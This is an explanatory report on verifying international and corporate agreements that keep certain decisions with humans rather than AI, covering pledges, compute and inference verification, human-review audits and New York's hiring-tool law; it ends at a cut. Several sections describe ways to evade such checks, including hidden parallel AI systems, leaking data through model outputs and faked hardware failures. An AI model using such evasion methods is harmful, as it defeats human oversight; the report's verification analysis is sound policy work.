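# Verifying compliance with agreements that restrict delegation of authority to AI

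## What limits on AI delegation are and what verifying them means

A delegation limit is a rule in an agreement that people must make or approve certain decisions, called covered decisions, rather than leave them to an AI system. Two governments might accept such a limit on the use of missiles, or a group of AI companies on changes to their own safety systems. Verifying the limit means finding out whether each party complies, and in particular whether a person still decides or only signs off on an AI system's choice. Few researchers have studied such verification directly, so most of the evidence comes from related work on autonomous weapons, control of AI chips, older arms treaties and laws on automated decisions.

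### Existing pledges

On 20 November 2026, just after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, could describe more than one rule. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). In the same sentence he limited the ban on autonomy to "major military actions", and later he spoke only of launching major operations. A missile-defence battery that fires by itself at an incoming rocket would break the broad version of the agreement but probably not the narrow one. Every version requires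 only that a person be "involved", which could mean a general weighing a plan for a day or a lieutenant clicking through it.

The report that AsiaOne carried is based on Bessent's spoken account and mentions no written text or means of checking compliance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The two leaders also differed on regulation. Trump warned in Shenzhen that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

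When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House and China's State Council published nearly identical sentences setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them. According to China's account of the talks, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi also proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Washington can use the incident channel to ask what happened after something goes wrong, but the channel gives it no way to find out whether a person or a program made the decision.

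Two years earlier Xi had joined a pledge about a much smaller set of decisions. Meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, he and President Joe Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. China had resisted a public declaration until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*, while a Biden administration memorandum from the month before had barred AI from bypassing launch procedures. The 2024 pledge exists in writing, and it requires human control over a decision, which is more than involvement. It came with no inspections or exchange of data either, and it probably needed none. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,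 said nobody feared either country was about to hand its arsenal to AI. Few leaders want a machine to take the launch decision from them, so each side could trust the other to keep the pledge out of self-interest. That reassurance doesn't extend further down the chain of command, because an armed force may fight better if it automates.

A treaty that covers those lower decisions is still some way off. UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The Convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports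 that the members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States entered the conference proposing five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns on the issue, but agency and radio reports agree with it on the outcome. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to negotiating a "framework protocol". A few hours later this had become an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning a draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. States spent the week on whether rules should bind them at all,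 and did not get as far as settling how compliance would be checked.

Accounts from that week also differ on how far delegation has already gone. NPR describes humans as still in control of the drones now in use, though very remotely. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts. An outsider who sees a drone hit a vehicle cannot easily tell whether a human was controlling it.

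### Why anyone would want such limits

One reason to limit delegation to AI is moral and legal. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is unacceptable however good the technology becomes. She added that a commander, unlike a machine, can be held responsible for breaching the laws of war.

A second reason to limit delegation applies well beyond weapons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without them. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer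 spending accounts for around 70%, so a business that ignores people soon runs short of workers or customers. If AI takes over the work and many of the choices, these systems will depend less on people, and deliberate influence will weaken too. A striking union would have little leverage over an employer with AI workers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have little financial reason to listen to its citizens.

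Competition drives delegation to AI. Managers who examine every investment or supply order will lose ground to a rival whose AI decides faster and, eventually, better. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and that employment law and payroll taxes add to the cost of human workers but hardly to that of AI. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop training people for it, and after some years have nobody left who can do it. The problem spreads from one area to another because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics. All of this can happen without any AI rebelling or any human wanting it. The case for an agreement is that a single firm or state that refuses to delegate falls behind, while a limit on all competitors at once would remove that disadvantage.

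In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a chain of mechanisms by which delegation to AI could lead to a loss of human control, but they did not estimate how fast each would work. They held that individual people still guided most economic activity at the time. A sceptic could object that delegation need not lead to loss of control, since an owner who hands a thousand decisions to an obedient AI may keep the power to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making individual AI systems obey their designers is not enough, because owners also face competitive pressure, and those who resist it lose out to those who do not. They also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour at the speed and scale they expect. This is a problem for limits on delegation, because a rule can keep a person formally in charge long after that person has lost the ability to follow the work.

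### The reply that aligned AI would make agreements possible

There is an optimistic reply. Suppose that AI systems are aligned, in the sense that each one does what the company or government behind it wants. Such systems would warn their owners that the race ends badly for them, and would help them negotiate an enforceable agreement to stop it. The reply rests on five premises:

1. The systems give honest and competent advice about long-term interests, including to an owner who would rather hear that it is winning.
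2. Each party prefers a world in which everyone keeps the limit to one in which nobody does. A government that expects to win the race outright may not.
3. Every competitor strong enough to matter joins. A limit on two firms fails if a third can take their customers.
4. Each party can find out whether the others comply, early enough to react.
5. A breach costs the offender more than it brings in. Courts can see to that within a country. Between states, the other parties have to do it themselves.

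Alignment largely supplies the first premise and helps with the second and third, since a good adviser may find a bargain that people have missed. It doesn't secure the fourth, because a system aligned with a government that wants to cheat will help it cheat skillfully. Aligned AI might design better verification methods, but a rival would still need reasons to trust those methods.

Some arithmetic shows how much the reply loses without the fourth premise. Let *g* be what a party gains by secretly delegating and *F* the penalty if the others conclude that it has cheated. Let *p* be the chance that they reach this conclusion about a cheat, and *q* the chance that they reach it, wrongly, about an honest party. Cheating is worth *g* − *pF* on average and honesty is worth −*qF*, so a party that counts only its own gains will comply when

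(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *g*.

Suppose a party gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if inspectors accuse it. If inspectors catch 30% of cheats (*p*) and falsely accuse 5% of honest parties (*q*), cheating raises the expected penalty by 12.5, which is more than the gain, so complying is the better choice. But if inspectors cannot tell a human decision from a rubber stamp, they accuse honest and dishonest parties equally often. Then *p* equals *q*, cheating does not raise the expected penalty, and increasing the penalty does not help.

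Even parties that don't want to cheat need verification. Suppose a state values the outcome at 10 if both sides comply with the limit, 8 if it delegates while its rival complies, 4 if both delegate, and 0 if only it complies. It would rather comply if its rival does. But if it puts the chance of the rival's compliance at *c*, complying is worth 10*c* and delegating is worth 8*c* + 4(1 − *c*), so complying is at least as good only when *c* is two-thirds or more. A state that puts that chance at 60% will delegate in self-defence. These numbers are invented, and a state that feared being left behind less would need less assurance. But any state with preferences in that order has some such threshold, and some AI agreements offer far better evidence than others that it has been met.

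### Real human control and nominal review

A person has real human control over a decision when they have the information, time, competence and power to decide otherwise, and use them. In nominal review, a person formally approves the AI's decision without examining it. Three invented cases show the difference.

A bank's AI recommends refusing a loan to a bakery. The credit officer has real control if she can open the accounts, notice that the system counted a one-off oven repair as a yearly cost, and grant the loan on her own authority. Her control is nominal if she has 200 applications to clear that day, her screen shows only a score and a button, and she must justify every departure from the score to her manager in writing.

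A housing office's system flags a tenant for undeclared income and recommends stopping his benefit. A caseworker with real control can phone the tenant, check his payslips and keep the payments running until she has an answer. An equally conscientious caseworker in another office cannot see the data behind the flag and has nothing to weigh against it, so he confirms it.

Suppose a military targeting system proposes a strike on a building. The commander sees the images and how old they are, knows the mistakes the system tends to make, has twenty minutes and a lawyer at hand, and has rejected proposals before without harm to his career. Another officer has to get through 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift. She approves them, spending an average of at most 72 seconds on each.

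In all three cases, a nominal reviewer leaves the same record as a real one: a name, a time and an approval. The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine doesn't distinguish them either, because careful and careless reviewers will both nearly always agree with a very good system. Telling them apart requires testing the review itself, for instance by inserting a case with a known error. The reason for the limit also matters. A court could still try the officer who had 72 seconds, so accountability survives in a thin legal sense, but human influence over the strike, which is the subject of the disempowerment argument, is lost.

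### Prover, Verifier and what each can see

The Prover is the party showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the party checking. In a treaty between two rivals, each side has both roles. When a regulator checks a company, the company is always the Prover and the regulator is always the Verifier, and the law can compel the company to open its files. No authority can compel states in this way, so they have to consent to being checked.

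Unilateral verification uses only what the Verifier can gather without the Prover's help or permission, such as satellite images, published budgets, intercepted messages, and the speed at which a rival's drones react. The Prover can still try to deceive the Verifier. In cooperative verification, the Prover takes part. It might list its covered decisions, let inspectors interview reviewers, or keep records that it cannot secretly alter. Satellites can detect a missile silo but not whether a colonel thought about an order before signing it, so verifying a delegation limit relies heavily on cooperation.

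The openness needed to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can use, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff. With delegation limits, the same document often contains both the evidence of compliance and the secret worth protecting. Suppose an air force wants to prove that its commanders actually weigh each strike. The natural evidence is the images they looked at and the time they took to decide. The images would show a rival how good the air force's sensors are. The decision times may do more damage, because a rival who learns that a decision usually takes six minutes will plan attacks that take five. Companies face a milder form of the problem, since the file that explains why a bank's officer overrode the AI may also show a competitor how the bank scores its customers.

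### Four technical tools

Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the tradeoff by letting a Prover show one fact about a record while keeping the rest private. The four tools below all work on records, so they cannot cover a decision that nobody logged.

A hash commitment fixes the content of a record now so that others can check it later. A standard program combines the record with a random string, which stops outsiders from guessing the record, and turns them into a short code. Nobody can feasibly construct a different record, even a slightly altered one, that produces the same code. A defence ministry could give a rival the code for Monday's strike log on Monday night, keep the log in a safe, and show it to inspectors a year later. The inspectors would recompute the code to check whether anyone had rewritten the log.

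A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a particular secret key. An officer's key card computes the signature from the secret key and the text of an order. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the order since it was signed, for example by altering a map coordinate. The signature shows that the card signed that text, but not that the officer read it, or even that the officer was holding the card.

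In a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover convinces the Verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks her which he did. If she were only guessing, she would answer correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. He never learns which ball is which colour. With much heavier mathematics, a ministry could prove that every order in a committed log bears the signature of one of twelve authorised officers, without showing the orders or who signed which.

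Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip, where even the machine's operator cannot read the data. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran, which outsiders can compare with the program they agreed to. Two rival companies could use such a machine to process both their decision logs and report only how many covered decisions lack human approval. Both companies would have to trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip.

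## Why checks on chips and training runs do not show who decides

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on compute, meaning the specialised chips that run AI and the work those chips do. That work is mostly training, which builds a model from data, and inference, in which the finished model produces answers. Checks on compute can show which chips a party owns, what they ran and whether this matches the party's declarations. They do not show how an answer is used after it leaves the data centre, and compliance with a delegation limit depends on that use. The same answer may be advice to an official in one office and a decision that software carries out in another.

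### How compute verification would work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that a Verifier has to confirm:

1. The work that the Prover declared is the work that its chips really did.
2. That work obeys the rules.
3. The declared chips did nothing else on a large scale.
4. The Prover has no hidden clusters of chips.

If all four claims hold, no large violation can have happened. A violator needs to defeat only one of the checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it.

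Verification starts with finding the chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Or each chip could report its own position by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips from the factory to work better than searching for secret buildings, because so few companies make chips.

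The Verifier next accounts for the chips' computing time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the Verifier can confirm declared jobs that used 7.1 million of them, at most 100,000 remain for anything else, the equivalent of about 140 chips running all month. The Verifier can use sensors to check the declarations, because a job that draws more power or takes longer than it should may be hiding another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current that the chips draw, and cites recordings in which bursts of training are hidden inside the declared serving of a model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such outside measurements alone would be reliable against a state trying to disguise its work.

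For training, the Prover keeps the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. The Verifier repeats random stretches of the run on trusted hardware to see whether one saved copy leads to the next. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover might construct records of training that never happened, so this check needs further tests to catch forgeries. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors physically limit the data flowing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Text answers would still get through, but the groups could not exchange enough data to train a large model together efficiently.

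Inference is harder to check because there is so much of it. In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed checking a random sample. The Prover first sends hash commitments to all its records, and only then does the Verifier choose which to examine. A Prover who knew the choice in advance could falsify everything else. For each chosen record, trusted hardware runs the declared model on the same input and compares the answers. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

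1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of exposing a Prover who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

Repeating an answer exactly is difficult because models generate text partly at random and chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. The Prover therefore has to record the random numbers it used. *DiFR* (2025) found that replaying inference with the same random numbers exposes even subtle changes in how a model runs. It did not test speculative decoding, a method some providers use to speed up answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) used similar checks against a thief who steals a model by hiding pieces of it in its answers. For one model,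 the checks would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and commits to a log of each answer, while an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and sends queries at random times.

Cankaya and colleagues would go further and record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Their proposed gateway sits on the wires between the data centre and the outside world. It overwrites the fields in each packet's header where an operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. It also hashes the contents and sends the Verifier only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of that signal, so the Prover can see that nothing else gets out. Months later the Verifier can pick a hash and require the Prover to produce the matching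 data in a protected facility. The design does not rely on any processor that both sides must trust, but it assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the building, and nobody has yet tested the whole device.

Most of the other methods are also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority needed years of research and development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests trying some of them on export controls first. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. On 24 November 2026, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which explores what the two countries could and could not verify together.

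### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues ranked several types of AI agreement by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal. They could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of such effort. The prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons are "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. The ranking is based on expert judgment and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it.

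Limits on delegation do not appear in the ranking. A limit on military decisions would share the problems of the weapons category, where almost any detail about a system could help an enemy defeat it. A limit on companies might look more promising, since their AI mostly runs in data centres. But the favourable rating for data centres concerns rules about what the chips compute, and even there Harack and colleagues find deployment, the use of finished models, generally harder to govern than development. They give four reasons:

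- People use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, so it is hard to write and enforce rules that fit every context.
- Checking use exposes more private or secret information than checking development does.
- A small amount of use can do great harm, for example by helping someone to build a biological weapon, so the Verifier has to examine a large share of it.
- Most methods of confirming that a model produced a given answer are many times slower than producing the answer.

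Work since July 2025, such as *DiFR* and *IMMACULATE*, has weakened the point about speed, but the other three still apply fully to delegation. Whether an official may rely on an AI's answer depends on the office, the case and the official's powers. The evidence is in medical records, customer files or intelligence reports. A single strike ordered by an AI could matter more than a million routine answers.

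### Identical outputs, different decisions

Harack and colleagues illustrate the problem of context with a model that finds security flaws in software. A researcher who wants to repair a system and a criminal who wants to break into it may send the same request and receive the same reply, in which case no one could tell from the computation alone whether the use was permitted.

Checks on compute can confirm that a declared model ran, but they don't show whether a person decided what to do with its output. Suppose a benefits agency runs one model for all its offices, and the model returns the line "Refuse: income above the limit." In the first office, a caseworker reads it, phones the applicant about an odd payslip and decides the case herself. In the second, a program reads the line and sends a refusal letter. In the third, a caseworker clicks "accept" without looking at the file. All three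 offices pass every check on compute, because the declared model ran, nobody altered the log and the hashes match, but only the first has real human control.

The table compares verifying limits on large training runs with verifying limits on delegation. The delegation entries are inferred from work on compute and weapons, which did not cover delegation limits specifically.

| | Large training runs | Delegated decisions |
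|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Thousands of specialised chips working for months, with the power and cooling they need | Possibly a few chips, or an ordinary computer |
| Chokepoints | Few: one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines for printing them | No comparable ones: any office or command post can act on an AI's answer |
| Does a violation look different from compliance? | Often: large-scale training needs far more data to flow between groups of chips than inference does, though a cheat may disguise it | Not in the computation: the model, input and output can all be the same |
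| How fast can a party reverse a violation before an inspection? | It can stop a run at once, but the chips remain and their hours still need explaining | In minutes, by changing a software setting or putting a person in front of the screen |
| Private data the Verifier must check | The model, its code and its training data, much of which protected hardware could examine without showing it to inspectors | The files behind each decision, and evidence of how the reviewer handled them |

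About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Harack and colleagues write that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make leading chips. Inspectors can monitor a handful of factories, but they have no comparable place to observe officials deferring to software.

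Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed inspecting military machines by tracing their commands instead of counting chips. He observed that AI control leaves no obvious visible marker on a machine such as a drone. He suggested that states open only the relevant parts to inspectors, such as the system that releases weapons, and keep the rest secret. Inspectors would then trace where the open part gets its instructions. The drone would pass if the order to fire could come only from a human operator's controls. If the order could come from a secret part, inspectors would have to assume that an AI might send it.

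This comes closer to showing delegation than any count of chips, but it traces a command only as far as the operator's controls. The operator may be pressing the button because another AI told him to. Harack and colleagues describe a simpler way around such a rule, in which a remote automated system sends the firing signal to a drone that cannot fire by itself. This has a military disadvantage, since the drone must stay in contact with the remote system and an enemy can jam the link. Jamming is rarely a problem for an office network. Mittelsteadt also points out that a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors leave.

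### Proving a negative and the secret parallel system

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one, or that no team in its government is doing a certain kind of work, takes much more evidence and still leaves some doubt. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Verifiers usually start with declarations, because these contain specific claims that inspectors can test, and then look for anything missing. Verification is easier when a violation requires something that exists in a known and limited quantity, such as compute, because any chip-hour that inspectors trace to permitted work could not have been used for a violation.

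Delegation depends on no such limited input. Even if an agency proves that its staff made 10,000 decisions themselves, it has used up nothing it would need to have AI make another 10,000.

An agency can exploit this gap by running a secret parallel system. It keeps a declared process with trained caseworkers and complete logs, while an undeclared server reads the same files and produces its own verdicts, which managers pass to the caseworkers as "guidance". Inspectors who look only at the declared process find nothing wrong.

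Such a system could be tiny. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a busy data centre produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 173 million a day. If the AI writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each decision, one chip could make about 17,000 decisions a day. Large models need several chips working together, and a small installation would be less efficient. But even at a tenth of that rate per chip, ten chips would make about 17,000 decisions a day.

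Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips running for months, and acknowledge that smaller deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways of verifying and enforcing agreements on AI hardware, but excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. To rule out small parallel systems, a Verifier would therefore have to monitor gaming computers as well as data centres.

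A party could also run the secret system inside a declared data centre and smuggle out its decisions, which contain very little information. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would not stop this, because an operator can still hide messages in the wording of the model's answers. They estimate that, even if inspectors replay answers to check them, a cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. Making answers exactly repeatable could shrink that leak towards zero, but the operator could still leak up to about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. Extracting a large model at that rate would take millions of years, but the operator could still send up to about a thousand "approve" or "refuse" decisions a day for a list of cases agreed in advance. Cankaya and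 colleagues acknowledge that hidden computation with very small signals remains a risk, and say that stopping it would take further checks on the work inside the cluster.

### What compute checks can still contribute

If inspectors can account for nearly all of a party's chips, they can limit how much AI work it does in secret. Suppose they can explain 99% of the work of a 10,000-chip cluster. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 100 chips, which at the rate above could make 1.7 million short decisions a day. That limit is too high to stop the party from secretly using AI to decide benefit claims or loan applications. It restricts very large tasks more. If a team of AI agents needs 10 billion tokens to run one research project, those 100 chips could complete fewer than two projects a day.

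Compute checks can also prove which model ran. A delegation agreement might allow officials to consult only models that both parties have tested, for example to confirm that they set out the evidence on each side instead of just giving a verdict. A Verifier could then catch a party that ran a different model on its declared chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists claims that such tools might support, including that certain chips are doing only inference, that a model in use has passed particular tests, and that training follows agreed code. None of these claims concerns what people do with a model's output. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, so the parties to a delegation agreement could ask for tools closer to their needs.

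The inference log is probably the most useful contribution. If it establishes the time of every output, inspectors can compare it with the record of human approvals. If a model recommended a strike at 14:00:00 and an officer's key signed the order at 14:00:02, the officer had no time to examine the recommendation. A signature twenty minutes later would not show whether he had examined it. Recommendations that led to action without any matching approval would be stronger evidence of a violation, but finding them requires linking the log to events outside the data centre. The comparison also depends on the approval record being as hard to falsify as the inference log.

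A Verifier could also check who receives the outputs. Harack and colleagues include limits on which users may ask sensitive questions among the rules a data centre could enforce. An agreement could require a model to answer only named reviewers' accounts. This would block a direct connection between the model and the software that sends refusal letters, but someone could get around it by writing a program that logs in as a reviewer.

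### Would control of compute be enough?

Harack and colleagues prefer agreements on the inputs to AI over agreements on its use. They compare this to controlling coal and steel instead of tanks. Inputs are easier to check, and an agreement on them can hold even if AI becomes more or less powerful than expected. One could extend this argument to say that controlling compute makes direct checks on delegation unnecessary, because parties that cannot build or run an AI good enough to do a general's job cannot delegate that job to one.

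The argument is strongest for the kinds of delegation that use the most compute. An AI company that hands its research over to AI still needs chips for experiments, so a cap on those chips would slow the research whether people or AI directed it. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Replacing human labour across whole economies, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, would take an enormous amount of computing, so a cap on inference would slow that too.

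The argument fails for most other covered decisions. Capable models already exist, and a cap on new training would leave them in use. Harack and colleagues warn that control over use may be very limited once people can copy models freely. The models need little hardware and will need less over time. Baker and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to make it impractical to hold back any given capability indefinitely, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A cap that stopped AI from deciding on loans would have to cover office computers, and it would also stop AI from helping a loan officer think a case through. A party that wants to allow such help but forbid delegation needs a rule about what people do, and some way to check it.

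Compute controls could support such a rule if the hardware required a person's approval. Harack and colleagues describe chips that stay locked until they receive a signed authorisation for the planned work, although no reliable system of this kind exists yet. An agreement could require a named official to sign before each large training run or each new military deployment. That might work for a few major decisions a month, but it would probably not work for an agency that makes 10,000 a day. The chips would also unlock for a valid signature even if the official had not read the plan.

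## Declaring which decisions stay with humans

Verification of a delegation limit has to start from a list of decisions, much as verification of a chip agreement starts from a list of chips. Only the party that makes the decisions can write this list, called the declaration, which also names the AI systems involved and the people responsible. The declaration proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can compare it with payrolls, computer logs and other records that the party keeps for its own reasons. If a ministry declares only that "humans make all final decisions", its declaration is too vague to check against a payroll.

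### What a declaration has to contain

A declaration can be checked only if it states the classes of covered decision, the number of each made per month, the AI systems that feed into them, the human roles with the power to decide, the number of people in those roles, and the hours they work. Here is an invented example for one office of a benefits agency.

| Item | Entry for October | What inspectors can compare it with |
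|---|---|---|
| Covered decisions | Refusing or stopping housing benefit | The law that gives the agency its powers |
| Number made | 3,020 refusals, 1,160 stops | Letters sent, payments that ended |
| AI systems | An income-matching model, version 4.2, which produces a flag and a one-line reason | Purchase contracts, the model's own log |
| Decisions with no AI output on file | 610 | The model's log |
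| Who decides | Caseworkers; team leaders for any stop affecting a family with children | Permissions in the case system |
| Staff | 22 caseworkers, 3 team leaders | Payroll and leave records |
| Working hours | Monday to Friday, 08:30 to 17:00 | Times stamped on decisions |
| Desks without AI | No AI system ranks, drafts or recommends anything in appeals or hardship payments | Software on those desks, interviews with staff |

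The declared volume, staffing and working hours together also limit the average time staff can have spent on each case. A refusal stamped 03:12 on a Sunday contradicts the declared hours, and a refusal letter for a case missing from the total would show that the agency had left out at least one decision.

American employment law is starting to require something similar. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, SB5, that takes effect in October 2027. Employers who use an automated tool will have to tell applicants and employees its trade name, its purpose, the kind of decision, the personal data it analyses, the sources of that data and a contact address. A delegation agreement could copy most of these fields. The trade name is particularly useful, because a Verifier could ask the vendor who its customers are. But the notice is for a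 single applicant, so it includes no volumes, staffing or hours, and an inspector could not tell from it whether a recruiter handles 20 applications a day or 2,000.

An armed force would hesitate to publish even the sample declaration above, since an enemy could use the staffing and hours to work out when the fewest people are on duty. It could declare ranges instead of exact figures. It could also give its rival a hash commitment to the full version and reveal the contents later, but until then the rival could not discover a false entry.

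### New York City's Local Law 144

Hiring provides the best real test of a rule that depends on how far a tool replaces human judgement. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates "automated employment decision tools". An employer may use such a tool to assess candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

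This is not a delegation limit, because an employer who meets these conditions may let the software reject everyone. But the duties apply only when the software does enough of the deciding, so the city had to define how much is enough. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives that phrase a three-part definition. A tool is covered if the employer does any of the following:

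1. relies solely on the tool's "simplified output" and considers no other factor;
2. uses that output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
3. uses that output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

A simplified output is a prediction or classification, such as a score, a tag, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for the public, adds that the rules cover screening at any stage, and that the employer is responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool.

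The second part is easy to satisfy on paper, even though it looks precise. Suppose a firm ranks applicants by adding 40% of a program's mark to 60% of an interviewer's mark. The program seems to fall outside the rule because the interview has more weight. But if interviewers give nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the program's marks run from 1 to 10, the interview can move an applicant's total by 0.6 points and the program can move it by 3.6. The program then largely determines who gets the job.

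Many recruiters use no formula, and one who sees a score next to a CV may not know how much it swayed her. The rule therefore depends on something that happens in the recruiter's head, and her employer reports it.

### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

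It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the data do not support this. Each employer judges for itself whether its software meets the three-part definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgement. Wright and colleagues call the result null compliance: an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the rule or was never subject to it. They list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence:

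- It uses no such tool.
- It has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for or waiting on an auditor.
- It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it.
- It sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows.
- It posted the documents where the students did not find them.

The survey doesn't establish how many of the 391 employers were covered, so the number of covered employers that had not posted an audit could be anywhere from zero, if only the 18 with audits were covered, to 373, if all were.

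Employers also have reason to stay silent, because an audit can supply evidence for a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. The audit divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the most-selected group, and American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have decided that their tools were not covered.

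A list of each vendor's customers would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties because one gives the score more influence than the other. Checks on compute fail for the same reason, since they don't show how much influence a score has.

### The state audit

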